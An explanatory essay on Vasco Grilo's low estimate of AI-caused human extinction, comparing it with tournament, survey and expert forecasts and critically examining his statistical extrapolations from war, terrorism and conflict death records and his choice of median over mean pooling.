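# Vasco Grilo's case that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction

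## What Grilo claims and how it compares with other forecasts

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, the death of every living human, within decades or sooner. Others consider the danger tiny, and Vasco Grilo, a quantitative researcher, is firmly in this group. He writes on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do the most good. Many people there regard AI catastrophe as the world's most pressing problem. Grilo's claim is only about extinction. Existential risk also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and people could survive disempowerment, in which they lose control of their future.

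Grilo published his estimate in June 2024 in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). He guessed that the annual risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 10^-7, or 1 in 10 million. This includes extinction from every cause, so his estimate for AI alone can be no higher. In a later comment he gave the equivalent ten-year risk, 10^-6, and said this was roughly his own chance of dying from lightning in that time. He has also written "like 10^-7" for a whole decade, which is ten times lower. He does not appear to have formally revised his estimate since. Forum comments still linked to the bet post in July 2026, and no title in his list of posts from June to September 2026 announces a new extinction estimate.

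The main posts came out within eight months, on dates that the EA Forum's *Human extinction* page and Grilo's own website confirm:

- 2 December 2023: *Can a terrorist attack cause human extinction? Not on priors*
- 25 January 2024: *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors*
- 25 February 2024: *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*
- 10 May 2024: an analysis of the forecasts from a large tournament on extinction risk
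- 4 June 2024: the bet
- 9 June 2024: *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*
- 19 June 2024: *Can a conflict cause human extinction? Yet again, not on priors*
- 15 July 2024: *Can a pandemic cause human extinction? Possibly, at least on priors*

Grilo based his AI figure on the typical lifetime of mammal species and a judgement about human control, whereas his posts on terrorism, war and conflict extrapolate from records of past deaths. His preferred estimate of the extinction risk from war was 6.36*10^-14 a year, more than a million times lower than his figure for extinction as a whole. Stephen Clare, whose earlier estimate for war Grilo was disputing, objected that such a small number could hardly be right. Grilo replied that an AI extinction risk that low "would not make sense", and that he would treat AI killing everyone as AI risk, separate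 from great power war.

Grilo connects the two arguments in one place, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024), where he wrote that only extraordinary evidence could justify giving an AI, biological or nuclear conflict a decent chance of causing extinction. So he uses the death records as a reason to distrust high estimates for AI, even though he doesn't calculate his own estimate from them.

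### Priors, best guesses and yearly risks

Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by the end of June, but fourteen of the last twenty kitchens this builder fitted ran late. Those twenty jobs are the reference class, the set of past cases someone has picked for comparison, and the base rate of late jobs is 14 in 20. A customer who knows nothing else would start with a prior of 70% that this kitchen will be late. This is the outside view, which relies on the record of similar jobs. The inside view uses the details of this job, such as the cabinets having arrived and the electrician having three free days. After weighing both, the customer might settle on a best guess of 50%. A neighbour could still object to the reference class, because those twenty kitchens were in new flats and this house is 120 years old.

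Grilo distinguishes between a prior and a best guess. The 10^-7 is a best guess, but the 6.36*10^-14 for war was a prior, and he told Clare that it was not his best guess.

Most forecasters give the risk over a century or until 2100, so their figures have to be converted to yearly risks to compare them with Grilo's. If the risk is r every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 - r)^n. Setting this equal to 1 - R, where R is the risk over the whole period, gives r = 1 - (1 - R)^(1/n). Clare, for example, had put the risk of extinction through war at 0.95% for the 77 years from 2023 to 2099. Grilo converted that to 1 - (1 - 0.0095)^(1/77), or 0.0124% a year. For small risks, dividing by the number of years gives almost the same answer. The weak point of the conversion is that it assumes a constant risk. Someone who expects machines to overtake people in the 2030s will put much of the danger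 around then, and a yearly average doesn't show that.

### The forecasts on one scale

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) gives a probability of existential catastrophe for each of several causes over the following hundred years. Ord put unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and asteroids at 1 in a million. His figure for AI comes to about 0.1% a year.

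AI safety specialists now tend to give higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, polled attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. One respondent who saw a significant chance of disempowerment put extinction itself below 10%. Critics on the forum pointed out that such a meeting selects for people who are already worried.

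The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that, if AI did take over, literal extinction would follow in about a quarter of cases. If he is right, the wider definition explains only a factor of around four, whereas the gap with Grilo's estimate is a factor of tens of thousands. Some high estimates also don't depend on the wider definition. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, or more than 1% a year.

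The most detailed forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term forecasting questions, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for persuading others. The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that few changed their minds. The median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. "Extinction" here included a fall in world population below 5,000.

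*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo 2024) converts the individual forecasts into annual risks over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. Of the 163 forecasts for AI, seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo left the zeros out of his averages because nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive, though he supposed that these forecasters meant a very small number. The median of the rest was 0.0129% a year, or about 1% for the whole period. The 5th percentile was 0.00000121% a year and the 95th was 0.593%, which is 489,000 times as high. Replacing the median with another common average changes the central figure by a factor of 22 at most, so the estimate depends far more on which forecaster one trusts than on how one combines the forecasts.

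| Forecast | Outcome and period | As stated | Roughly, per year | Multiple of Grilo's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo, 2024 | Extinction, any cause, next ten years | 10^-7 a year | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| XPT superforecasters, median | Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 1 in 8 million | about 1 |
| XPT superforecasters, median | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |
| All XPT forecasters, median without zeros | Extinction from AI by 2100 | about 1% | 1 in 7,800 | 1,300 |
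| XPT AI experts, median | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | 4,000 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI, 2021–2120 | 10% | 1 in 950 | 10,000 |
| Summit attendees, 2026, median | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 1 in 260 | 40,000 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | over 10% | over 1 in 100 | over 100,000 |

Grilo's estimate is therefore about 1,300 times lower than the tournament's median AI forecast, but still within the range of forecasts. About fifteen of the 163 forecasters gave lower figures, counting those who answered zero. Because his estimate covers all causes, though, it is better compared with the 157 forecasts of extinction from any cause. Their median was 0.0287% a year and their 5th percentile was 1.27*10^-7, which puts Grilo's estimate just inside the lowest twentieth of the non-zero answers.

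Surprisingly, the superforecasters' forecast for 2030 almost exactly matches Grilo's annual estimate. Their median for extinction from AI by the end of that year was 10^-6, or 1.25*10^-7 a year over eight years. But their forecast for 2100 is nearly 400 times higher per year. Timing probably explains much of the difference, since one of the main arguments for low forecasts in the tournament was that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive soon enough. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters who responded gave a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, which rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour across the board) would exist by 2070. Their near-term agreement with Grilo therefore partly reflects an expectation of slow AI progress, so it supports his case less the faster AI advances.

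### Do people default to numbers between 1% and 99%?

Grilo suspects that others give much higher estimates because people tend to pick a probability between 1% and 99% for an event whose mechanics they don't understand. That range covers nearly all of the scale from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of most everyday events fall within it. But a probability can be any number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below 1%, so a guess of 1% could be far too high without feeling extreme.

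The tournament's organisers also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million, almost six orders of magnitude lower, when it asked for odds. The two versions also showed people different example probabilities, so the format may not be the whole cause. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous, because even a drop of three or four orders of magnitude in the expert median would turn a serious risk into a remote one.

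The participants' briefing material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant, whose own forecast was 22%, suspected that Ord's 10% had acted as an upper limit because nobody wanted to look more extreme than the best-known pessimist. If so, the briefing lowered some forecasts.

All this shows that an untrained person's answer carries very little information about the size of a tiny risk. The lower answer isn't necessarily right, because asking for odds can push answers down just as asking for percentages can push them up. Grilo's explanation also fits some groups better than others. All 59 summit answers lay between 5% and 95%, as he would predict. But about half of the tournament's AI forecasts for 2100 were below 1%, and the superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.0001%. These forecasters were plainly willing to give very small numbers, yet most of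 them still put the risk for the whole century well above Grilo's estimate.

### How far to trust the superforecasters

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, where they can check their answers and improve. No one can do that with forecasts about 2100. Habits that work over short periods, such as predicting that little will change, may fail badly when the question is about a rare break with the past. Until a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who always gives a 2% annual risk of one will usually look worse than a forecaster who gives zero.

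The superforecasters' record on AI is already poor. In 2022, their median forecast was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but one did in 2025. They also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4 alone probably cost about $60 million. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT was released, but later news did not obviously raise superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. In a survey that the evaluation group METR published in August 2025, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.15%, though METR had asked for an intuitive impression rather than a worked forecast.

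Some participants had doubts about the tournament. One, whom the organisers apparently counted as a superforecaster, denied being one and said that only about a third of the group joined the discussion. Another remembered forecasters who thought an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

Relying on the experts instead is also problematic. About 42% of them had attended an EA meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and people who already fear AI may have been more likely to sign up. Extinction by AI would also involve humanity losing a struggle, and knowing how to build software gives no special insight into how that struggle would go. The forecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of the risk from every source, which is some evidence for the sceptics. But superforecasters are a small community, and they may have predicted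 well simply because they know one another's opinions.

Grilo's low estimate affected his views on where to donate. By June 2024, 78% of his donations had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports AI safety work. But he had grown sceptical about the value of reducing existential risk, and he wrote in the bet post that he now thought the best use of money was improving animal welfare.

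## Estimates from deaths in terrorism, war and other conflict

Grilo wrote his war post in response to Clare's estimate of about a 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century. Clare gave 35% credence to the view that the risk of war has stayed constant, with one war every two years and a 0.06% chance of each causing extinction. He gave the other 65% to a "durable peace", with one war every five years and half the risk per war. Clare based that halving on a sense of how much international norms and nuclear deterrence have changed, without a formal model. The weighted averages are 23.5 wars by 2100 and a risk of about 0.04% in each. Multiplying them gives Clare's total of 0.95%, or 0.0124% a year.

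The risk per war came from *Only the Dead*, a book in which the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to war deaths. Under this power law, any new war has a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people.

A power law, or Pareto distribution, has the tail distribution P(X > x) = (m/x)^α. Here X is the number of deaths, m is the smallest number the distribution covers, and α, the tail index, determines how quickly the probability falls as the number of deaths rises. If α is 1, the probability that a war exceeds a given death toll falls by a factor of ten each time that toll is multiplied by ten. Grilo objected that this rule has to fail at some point. It makes the step from 8 billion deaths to 80 billion as likely as the step from 800 million to 8 billion, even though there are fewer than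 80 billion people.

He preferred the generalised Pareto distribution. For deaths above a threshold u, its tail is P(X > x) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The tail is heavy, like a power law's, when ξ is positive, but when ξ is negative the distribution gives zero probability to death tolls above some maximum. David Roodman had found that replacing a power law with this distribution cut the estimated risk of an extreme solar storm about a hundredfold, and Grilo expected a much larger drop for wars. Clare agreed that the power law probably overstated the risk by quite a bit, and asked to see the numbers.

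### The war calculation

For *Can a war cause human extinction?* Grilo used the Correlates of War dataset, which covers 1816 to 2014. It counts combatants who died from fighting, disease or starvation, and excludes wars that killed fewer than 1,000 combatants in a year. Grilo calculated that these deaths were 0.0032% of the world population in the median year and 0.15% in the worst year.

He then kept only the worst 10% of years, about 20 of the 199, to find the shape of the extreme end of the distribution. He took the logarithms of those shares and sorted them into a histogram. For each of the 111 types of distribution in SciPy, a Python library, a program then searched for the parameters that brought the curve closest to the bars.

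To estimate total deaths from combatant deaths, Grilo assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths. Extinction within a year would then require combatant deaths equal to 50% of the world population, about 330 times the highest annual share on record. He multiplied each curve's probability of exceeding 50% by 10%, because only a tenth of years are in the tail.

The Pareto distribution gave an annual extinction risk of 0.0122%, almost exactly Clare's figure, and the generalised Pareto gave 0. Grilo preferred 6.36*10^-14, the median estimate from the 100 best-fitting curves. That median rises to 9.02*10^-10 if combatants are 10% of the dead and falls to 2.22*10^-15 if they are 90%. The choice of curve matters far more than the share of combatants. Grilo told Clare that if combatants are half of the dead, the 111 curves give annual risks from 0 to 2.95%.

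The same median gives an annual probability of 3.47*10^-8, or 1 in 29 million, that war kills a tenth of humanity. This seems much too low for a world with thousands of nuclear warheads, and Clare thought at least 1% a year was reasonable. But Grilo worked out that a curve reaches Clare's annual extinction risk only if a war that kills 10% of people in a year has at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone. Clare found that high, though "perhaps not ludicrously high", and allowed that the original extinction estimate might be about ten times too large.

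The two named curves also have a technical problem, because Grilo fitted them to the logarithms of the deaths rather than to the deaths themselves. He supported the generalised Pareto by citing extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events. The theory predicts that shape for the far tail of the deaths, but he acknowledged in a footnote that their logarithms needn't follow it. The Pareto is a power law, and a power law in deaths becomes an exponential curve in their logarithms. A Pareto fitted to the logarithms is therefore a different curve with a heavier tail, though the two can come close over the range that matters. Grilo called the match with Clare's figure remarkable, but some of it may be luck.

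### Terrorist attacks

In his December 2023 post on terrorism, Grilo applied the same program and distribution types to deaths from attacks as a share of the world population. He found an astronomically low risk of extinction there too. Power laws, which have heavy tails, also gave a tiny probability, so the result doesn't depend on a thin tail.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about six times as many as the next deadliest event. An attack that killed everyone would have to be more than two million times as deadly. Even much smaller extrapolations are uncertain. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard, in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), put the chance of at least one attack as large as the September 11 attacks since 1968 at 11% to 35%, a threefold range. The record of past attacks may also omit people who want to end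 humanity, because they would have little use for a smaller attack. It therefore contains little information about how many such people there are or what they could do with better technology.

### Six centuries of conflict

In June 2024 Grilo repeated the analysis in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, using Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, which covers the years 1400 to 2000. The catalog gave him 601 years of data instead of 199, and it includes civilian deaths, so he no longer had to guess the combatants' share of deaths.

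Grilo first fitted all the distribution types to the worst 10% of years, as before. The median extinction risk was 0, but the 95th percentile was about 5% a year. He rejected that figure as far too high, because humans facing that risk every year would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

The two named curves also swapped places from the war post. The generalised Pareto now gave 0.035% a year and the Pareto gave 0. This time Grilo had fitted the shares themselves instead of their logarithms. The fitted Pareto doesn't behave like a power law. Going from 0.1% to 1% of the population cuts its probability sixteenfold, but going from 1% to 10% cuts it by a factor of about 50 trillion. This is probably because the program can shift a curve sideways, and a Pareto shifted far enough looks like an exponential. So whether the generalised Pareto gives zero depends heavily on how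 one prepares the data.

Grilo put much more weight on a simpler method. Taking logarithms of the power law gives ln P(X > x) = α ln m − α ln x, which is a straight line with slope −α. He fitted a straight line to the two worst years, then the three worst, and so on up to all 601, and extended each line to the point where deaths equal the whole population. The lines get steeper as he drops the milder years, so the estimated risk falls.

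| Data | Curve and years fitted | Annual extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wars, 1816–2014 | Pareto, worst 10% (logarithms) | 0.0122% |
| Wars, 1816–2014 | Generalised Pareto, worst 10% (logarithms) | 0 |
| Wars, 1816–2014 | Median of the 100 best fits | 6.36*10^-14 |
| Conflicts, 1400–2000 | Pareto, worst 10% | 0 |
| Conflicts, 1400–2000 | Generalised Pareto, worst 10% | 0.035% |
| Conflicts, 1400–2000 | Straight line, worst 48% | about 0.012% |
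| Conflicts, 1400–2000 | Straight line, worst 33 years | 1.72*10^-10 |
| Conflicts, 1400–2000 | Straight line, worst 32 years | 8.98*10^-12 |

Grilo's estimate roughly matches Clare's when he uses nearly half of all years, but it is about 14 million times smaller when he uses only the 32 worst. He relied on the smaller estimate because extinction lies at the far end of the tail and he felt 32 points were enough. But adding one more year makes that estimate 19 times as high.

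### The correction for missing records

The 17th century probably explains this jump. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023), the version of Brecke's data that Grilo used, warns that the record is incomplete, especially for the distant past and outside Europe. Grilo asked Brecke what share of deaths the data cover. Brecke gave some figures as if "there was a gun to my head" and called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Based on these figures, Grilo assumed that the data cover 4% of actual deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700, 22.5% in 1800, 90% in 1900 and all of them in 2000, and that the share changed linearly between those years.

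He therefore multiplied the recorded deaths by about 12 for 1618 and about 11 for 1648, but by less than 1.1 for the years of the Second World War. This correction moved the worst years from the two world wars to the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648.

That war spanned parts of 31 calendar years, so it could fill nearly all of the 32 places. Grilo's summary statistics fit this. About 30 years have a corrected death share above 0.597%, but the 60th-worst year has only about 0.215%, a drop one would expect if a single long war filled the top of the list. If so, the line through the 32 worst years mostly measures how deaths varied within one war, and it becomes flatter once years from other conflicts are included. It has very little to do with how often a war becomes ten or a hundred times worse.

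The corrected numbers are also hard to believe. If at least 0.6% of humanity died in the conflict each year for thirty years, the total would be at least 18%. A single multiplier for the whole world is especially doubtful here, because a huge war in central Europe is among the conflicts of its time least likely to be missing from the catalogue.

### Clauset's criticism of the statistics

Clauset, who has worked on the statistics of conflict for two decades, commented on a draft of the war post. Grilo had argued that the far end of the tail usually bends downwards, so a power law fitted to all the data overstates the risk. Clauset replied that the far end contains the fewest events, so chance affects it most, and even data from a true power law will often seem to bend down there. Researchers therefore use algorithms to decide where the tail starts, instead of judging by eye.

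Grilo accepted the point about noise but still counted the bend as some evidence. He added that the true curve has to bend eventually, because deaths can't exceed the population, and that noisy data should make people rely more on this prior knowledge. But the population limit doesn't show where the bend begins. A power law could hold up to 100% of the population, and the probability it gives to higher death tolls would then be added to the probability of everyone dying. Grilo needs the curve to bend much earlier, near the worst years on record, where Clauset thinks the curve's appearance is misleading.

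Clauset also objected to R^2, the measure of fit that Grilo reported, which is 100% when a curve matches the data perfectly. In Clauset's view, a high R^2 does not show a good fit when the data have a heavy tail. The median R^2 for Grilo's 100 best curves was 99.7%, but he had set the number of bars in the histogram to the square root of the number of data points. About 20 years of data therefore gave him only four or five bars, which curves with several adjustable parameters can match very easily. Grilo had noticed the problem himself by the time he wrote the conflict post, where the generalised Pareto had a slightly higher R^2 than the Pareto, although he judged from the graph that it fit much worse.

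Clauset proposed instead testing which distributions are statistically plausible, then refitting those to resampled data to see how much the estimate varies. Grilo didn't carry out the tests. He replied that he knew of no reason to favour particular distributions, so he took the median of them all, a choice that Clare and others disputed.

Clauset pointed out that the results of extreme value theory hold only in the limit of infinitely many events, and nobody knows how close two centuries of wars come to that limit. Grilo answered that a power law is no better justified that far into the tail of the distribution. This is a fair criticism of Clare's estimate, but it means that neither Grilo nor Clare has a reliable curve for the tail.

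Clauset concluded that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science", and that no one should believe the estimates are accurate. Grilo replied that Clauset's own paper had appeared in *Science Advances* in 2018, so such work could presumably count as science. In that paper, Clauset fitted a power law to the same war data and estimated a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within 1,339 years, or about 0.05% a year. He did not estimate the chance of extinction there, which would require extrapolating much further. Grilo conceded that his own estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

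### Yearly deaths or whole wars

Researchers on war usually count the deaths in each war, and Clare was uneasy about Grilo's choice to count them by year. Grilo defended this by arguing that people keep having children during wars, so a war that killed 8 billion people over a century wouldn't end humanity. World population grew by 2.2% during the First World War and 4.85% during the Second. He also noted that the two ways of counting gave nearly the same result for a power law.

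Clare's stronger complaint was that the years aren't independent. Grilo's method treats each year as an independent draw from the same distribution, but a year in the middle of a world war is very likely to be followed by another terrible one. The two world wars account for 12 of the roughly 20 years he fitted in the war data, so the sample is really a handful of wars and the curves have less support than they appear to.

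Dependence between years also matters for extinction. A war could kill a third of the original population in each of three successive years. Only the last year would count as 100% mortality, and Grilo's curves assign such a year the same low probability whether or not most people died in the previous two.

### Whether past wars resemble future ones

Better statistics wouldn't help if future wars are a different kind of event from past ones. Clare argued that the Second World War was so large because globalisation and new weapons had shifted the whole range of possible outcomes, and that the range has shifted again since.

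Grilo's main reply was that conflict deaths as a share of the population have not clearly risen in six centuries, although weapons have become far more destructive. In *Variance of the annual conflict and epidemic/pandemic deaths*, Grilo (2024) measured a slight fall of 0.121 orders of magnitude per century and almost no trend in the variance. He suggested that ways of preventing damage tend to improve along with ways of causing it, and that the threat of terrible damage can deter war.

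But even the direction of this trend depends on Brecke's guess. The correction multiplies deaths by 25 in 1400 and by 1 in 2000, which by itself lowers the slope of the trend line by about 0.26 orders of magnitude a century. Without it, the death share would rise by about 0.14 orders of magnitude a century. Some of that rise must come from missing early records, so the true trend could go either way, and Grilo said he was unsure of its sign. A flat trend would also be weak evidence about weapons that countries have built but hardly used. Nuclear arsenals have added almost nothing to recorded deaths since 1945, though they may have made the worst possible war deadlier.

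Clare suggested that nuclear weapons might be the kind of extraordinary evidence that justifies a much higher estimate. Grilo partly agreed, but noted that the area the world's arsenals could destroy in a first strike had fallen by 89% since 1962. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* he also multiplied a 1.31% annual chance of a nuclear detonation in war by a 4.22% chance that this leads to a global food shortage, and then by a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage kills everyone, which gives an extinction risk of 5.53*10^-10 a year. The first two numbers alone give a risk of a global food shortage of about 1 in 1,800 a year, so the low result comes mostly from the third. Grilo then took the geometric mean of this estimate and his prior based on war deaths, which lowered it by a further factor of 93, to 5.93*10^-12.

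Ryan Greenblatt tested the approach on asteroids. Deaths from asteroids over the past 200 years would imply a negligible chance of an impact that kills a billion people, but astronomers have better evidence than death counts. Grilo replied that extrapolation gets less reliable the further it goes beyond the data, and that the worst recorded year for asteroids is at least seven orders of magnitude short of extinction, compared with about 2.5 for war. This is a reasonable answer for war, but it counts against his terrorism post, because the deadliest attack is more than six orders of magnitude short.

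In the thread *Vasco, how do your estimates account for model uncertainty?* Grilo compared conflicts to human heights. He said that future people might not resemble past ones, but the record of heights still suggests that a gigantic person is astronomically unlikely. Heights roughly follow a normal distribution, which has a very thin tail. The comparison assumes that war deaths have a similarly thin tail, which Clauset and Clare dispute and nobody has shown.

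His method doesn't lead him to dismiss every danger. In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) ran a similar analysis on deaths from epidemics and answered "possibly, at least on priors".

Another commenter asked whether one could conclude from deaths caused by cars and factory machines that AI, being a machine, can't cause extinction. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake, because advanced AI has too little in common with cars, but he thought past wars were a much better guide to future wars. He still considered the record of wars and terrorist attacks a strong basis for expecting humanity to survive an AI war or an AI terrorist attack. The AI danger that worried him most was that natural selection would favour AIs over humans, and he thought the best reference class for that was the extinction of other species.

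## How to combine models that disagree

Grilo fitted his curves to the same 20 or so years of war deaths, but the curves give very different extinction risks. Half of the 100 best give an annual risk below 1 in 10 trillion, while a few give more than 1%. Grilo combined them by taking the median, which is 6.36*10^-14. Their mean is 0.132%, about 20 billion times as high and ten times the estimate by Clare that Grilo was disputing.

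A handful of curves produce most of this mean. The 100 estimates add up to 13.2 percentage points, and no curve gives more than 2.95%, so at least five must contribute. The median's weakness is that it depends on how many curves Grilo includes. It is exactly 0 for the ten best fits and stays at 0 until he includes at least 84. Some of the zeros come from curves with a maximum death toll, and others are numbers too small for the program to distinguish from zero.

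Clare suggested the geometric mean, which multiplies n estimates together and takes the nth root. It doesn't help here because the best-fitting curve gives an estimate of zero, which makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other estimates are.

### Greenblatt's case for the mean

Ryan Greenblatt argued in the comments that the mean, or something close to it, is the right choice. The curves are rival hypotheses about war deaths, and at most one of them can be true. In that case probability theory gives a definite rule:

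P(extinction) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the extinction risk under one curve, and each w is the probability that the curve is correct. If the weights are equal, the result is the mean of the risks.

Suppose a forager thinks a mushroom has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of belonging to a species that always kills. The risk of dying from eating it is then 10%. If we split the forager's beliefs into ten equally likely hypotheses, the mushroom is harmless under nine of them, so the median risk is zero.

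Greenblatt imagined ten curves that each start with a weight of 10%, and assumed that the few data points in the tail barely change those weights. If one curve gives an annual risk of 0.0122%, as Grilo's power law does, the weighted mean is at least 0.00122%. Grilo asked Jaime Sevilla, who has written about pooling forecasts, for his opinion. Sevilla replied that the median has some intuitive appeal but the mean is more appropriate, because it shows that the possibility of a heavy tail dominates the uncertainty and that the priority is to rule out a heavy tail.

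### Grilo's defence of the median

Grilo agreed with Greenblatt in theory, since yearly deaths can't follow two different distributions at once. He still thought the median worked better in practice, mainly because very low estimates barely affect the mean. If seven forecasts are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on down to 0.00001%, the median is 0.01% but the mean is 1.59%. Grilo calculated that using the mean gives about the same result as dropping the four or five lowest forecasts and pooling the rest by a more moderate method.

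He also quoted an example in which an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with private information gives it 1 in 1,000. The mean of the two estimates is about 5%, and it hardly changes if the insider's estimate drops to 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of the odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%, so it makes better use of what the insider knows.

This argument is good for people who know different things, but it doesn't apply to the war curves. Grilo fitted them all to the same data, so a very low estimate from one curve doesn't reflect any evidence that the power law leaves out. The mean also takes low estimates into account when they come from rival hypotheses. In the example with seven numbers, the low ones are why the total is 1.59% and not 10%.

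Grilo also appealed to track records. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median had done better than the mean. He also mentioned that Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group, had once estimated the chance of a nuclear strike on London in a given month by dropping the highest and lowest of seven forecasts and taking the geometric mean of the rest. Those forecasts ranged from 0.000001% to 1%, but most were close to 0.1%, so the choice of method made little difference. The median was 0.1%, the mean was 0.2%, and Samotsvety's method gives about 0.07%. Success on questions like this is very weak evidence about which method to use when the methods differ by a factor of 20 billion.

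### How small the weight has to be

Grilo also replied that a model should get less weight when its answer is implausible. He ranked the curves by fit and added them one at a time. The first 33 have an average annual risk of about 10^-13. The 34th gives 0.0219%, and including it raises the mean to 6.45*10^-6, more than 50 million times as high. Grilo thought this curve should have much less influence, and "maybe roughly no weight".

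For the 34th curve to add less than 10^-13 to the total, "roughly no weight" has to mean a weight below about 5*10^-10, or 1 in 2 billion. A weight of one in a million would add 2*10^-10, about 2,000 times the average of the other 33. Grilo therefore has to be almost certain that the curve is wrong. He can't get that certainty from the data, because 102 of the 111 curves fit it with an R^2 of at least 99.7%.

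He supported his intuition with a formula from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. If someone estimates the value of an action at X, the formula adjusts it to X/(X^2 + 1), which shrinks as X grows beyond 1. The formula assumes a bell-shaped prior around zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate whose typical error is as large as X. But a bell-shaped prior already gives extreme values almost no probability, and the curves differ on whether extreme wars are that unlikely.

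Grilo's reply to Clare that high extinction risk "goes against the low prior established by historical conflicts" is similarly circular. He got that low prior by taking the median of the war curves, or by relying on the few worst years. The mean of the same curves is high, so the low prior can't be a reason to prefer the median.

Theory doesn't justify such a small weight either. Clare still gave the power law some credence because Braumoeller had offered theoretical reasons to expect one, and Clare knew of no such argument for the other curves. An earlier review by Clare and Rani Martin had found that other distributions also fit war deaths well, so a weight near 100% isn't justified. But if the power law has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, war alone contributes about 1.2*10^-7 a year to the risk of extinction, slightly more than Grilo's 10^-7 for all causes.

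### What survival can rule out

Some of the curves give absurd answers, and human survival is independent evidence against them. If the annual extinction risk is r, the chance of surviving the 601 years from 1400 to 2000 is (1 − r)^601.

| Source of the estimate | Annual extinction risk | Chance of surviving 601 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict curves, 95th percentile | 5.02% | 3.6*10^-14 |
| Highest war curve | 2.95% | 1.5*10^-8 |
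| Mean of 100 war curves | 0.132% | 45% |
| Power law for war | 0.0122% | 93% |

Grilo rejected the 5.02% for this reason. The same test nearly eliminates the highest war curve, so the mean of 0.132% is probably too high. But the test barely affects the power law. If the power law starts with a weight of 1%, it keeps about 93% of that weight and still contributes about 10^-6 a year, more than 10 million times the median.

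Human survival so far is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to notice if humans had gone extinct. Grilo replied that wars short of extinction would have left survivors to record them, and no recorded war came close to killing everyone.

Going further back doesn't help much. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the annual extinction risk from causes unrelated to human activity is below 1 in 870,000. This limit is 18 million times as high as Grilo's prior for war, and it doesn't cover weapons that people have had for only a few decades.

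### From a terrible war to extinction

Grilo's other independent argument was that Clare's estimate requires at least a 14.8% chance of extinction if a war kills a tenth of humanity in a year. When Clare conceded a tenfold overestimate, Grilo replied that the correction should be much larger. A curve that puts this chance at 1.44%, about a tenth as high, gives an annual extinction risk of 3.41*10^-7, about 360 times lower than Clare's figure. He acknowledged that Metaculus forecasters might find 14.8% reasonable. They predicted that a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people would have a 5% chance of killing 95% if it were nuclear, and a 10% chance if it were biological. But he thought a 95% loss would still be far from extinction.

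The 14.8% comes from the curves, though, so Clare doesn't have to accept it. Such a curve gives a war that kills a tenth of humanity a probability of at most 0.082% a year (0.0122% divided by 14.8%), or about once in 1,200 years. If the probability is instead 1% a year, as Clare suggested, a conditional chance of only 1.24% is enough for an extinction risk of 0.0124%. Clare could therefore accept Grilo's low conditional chance and still keep the original estimate.

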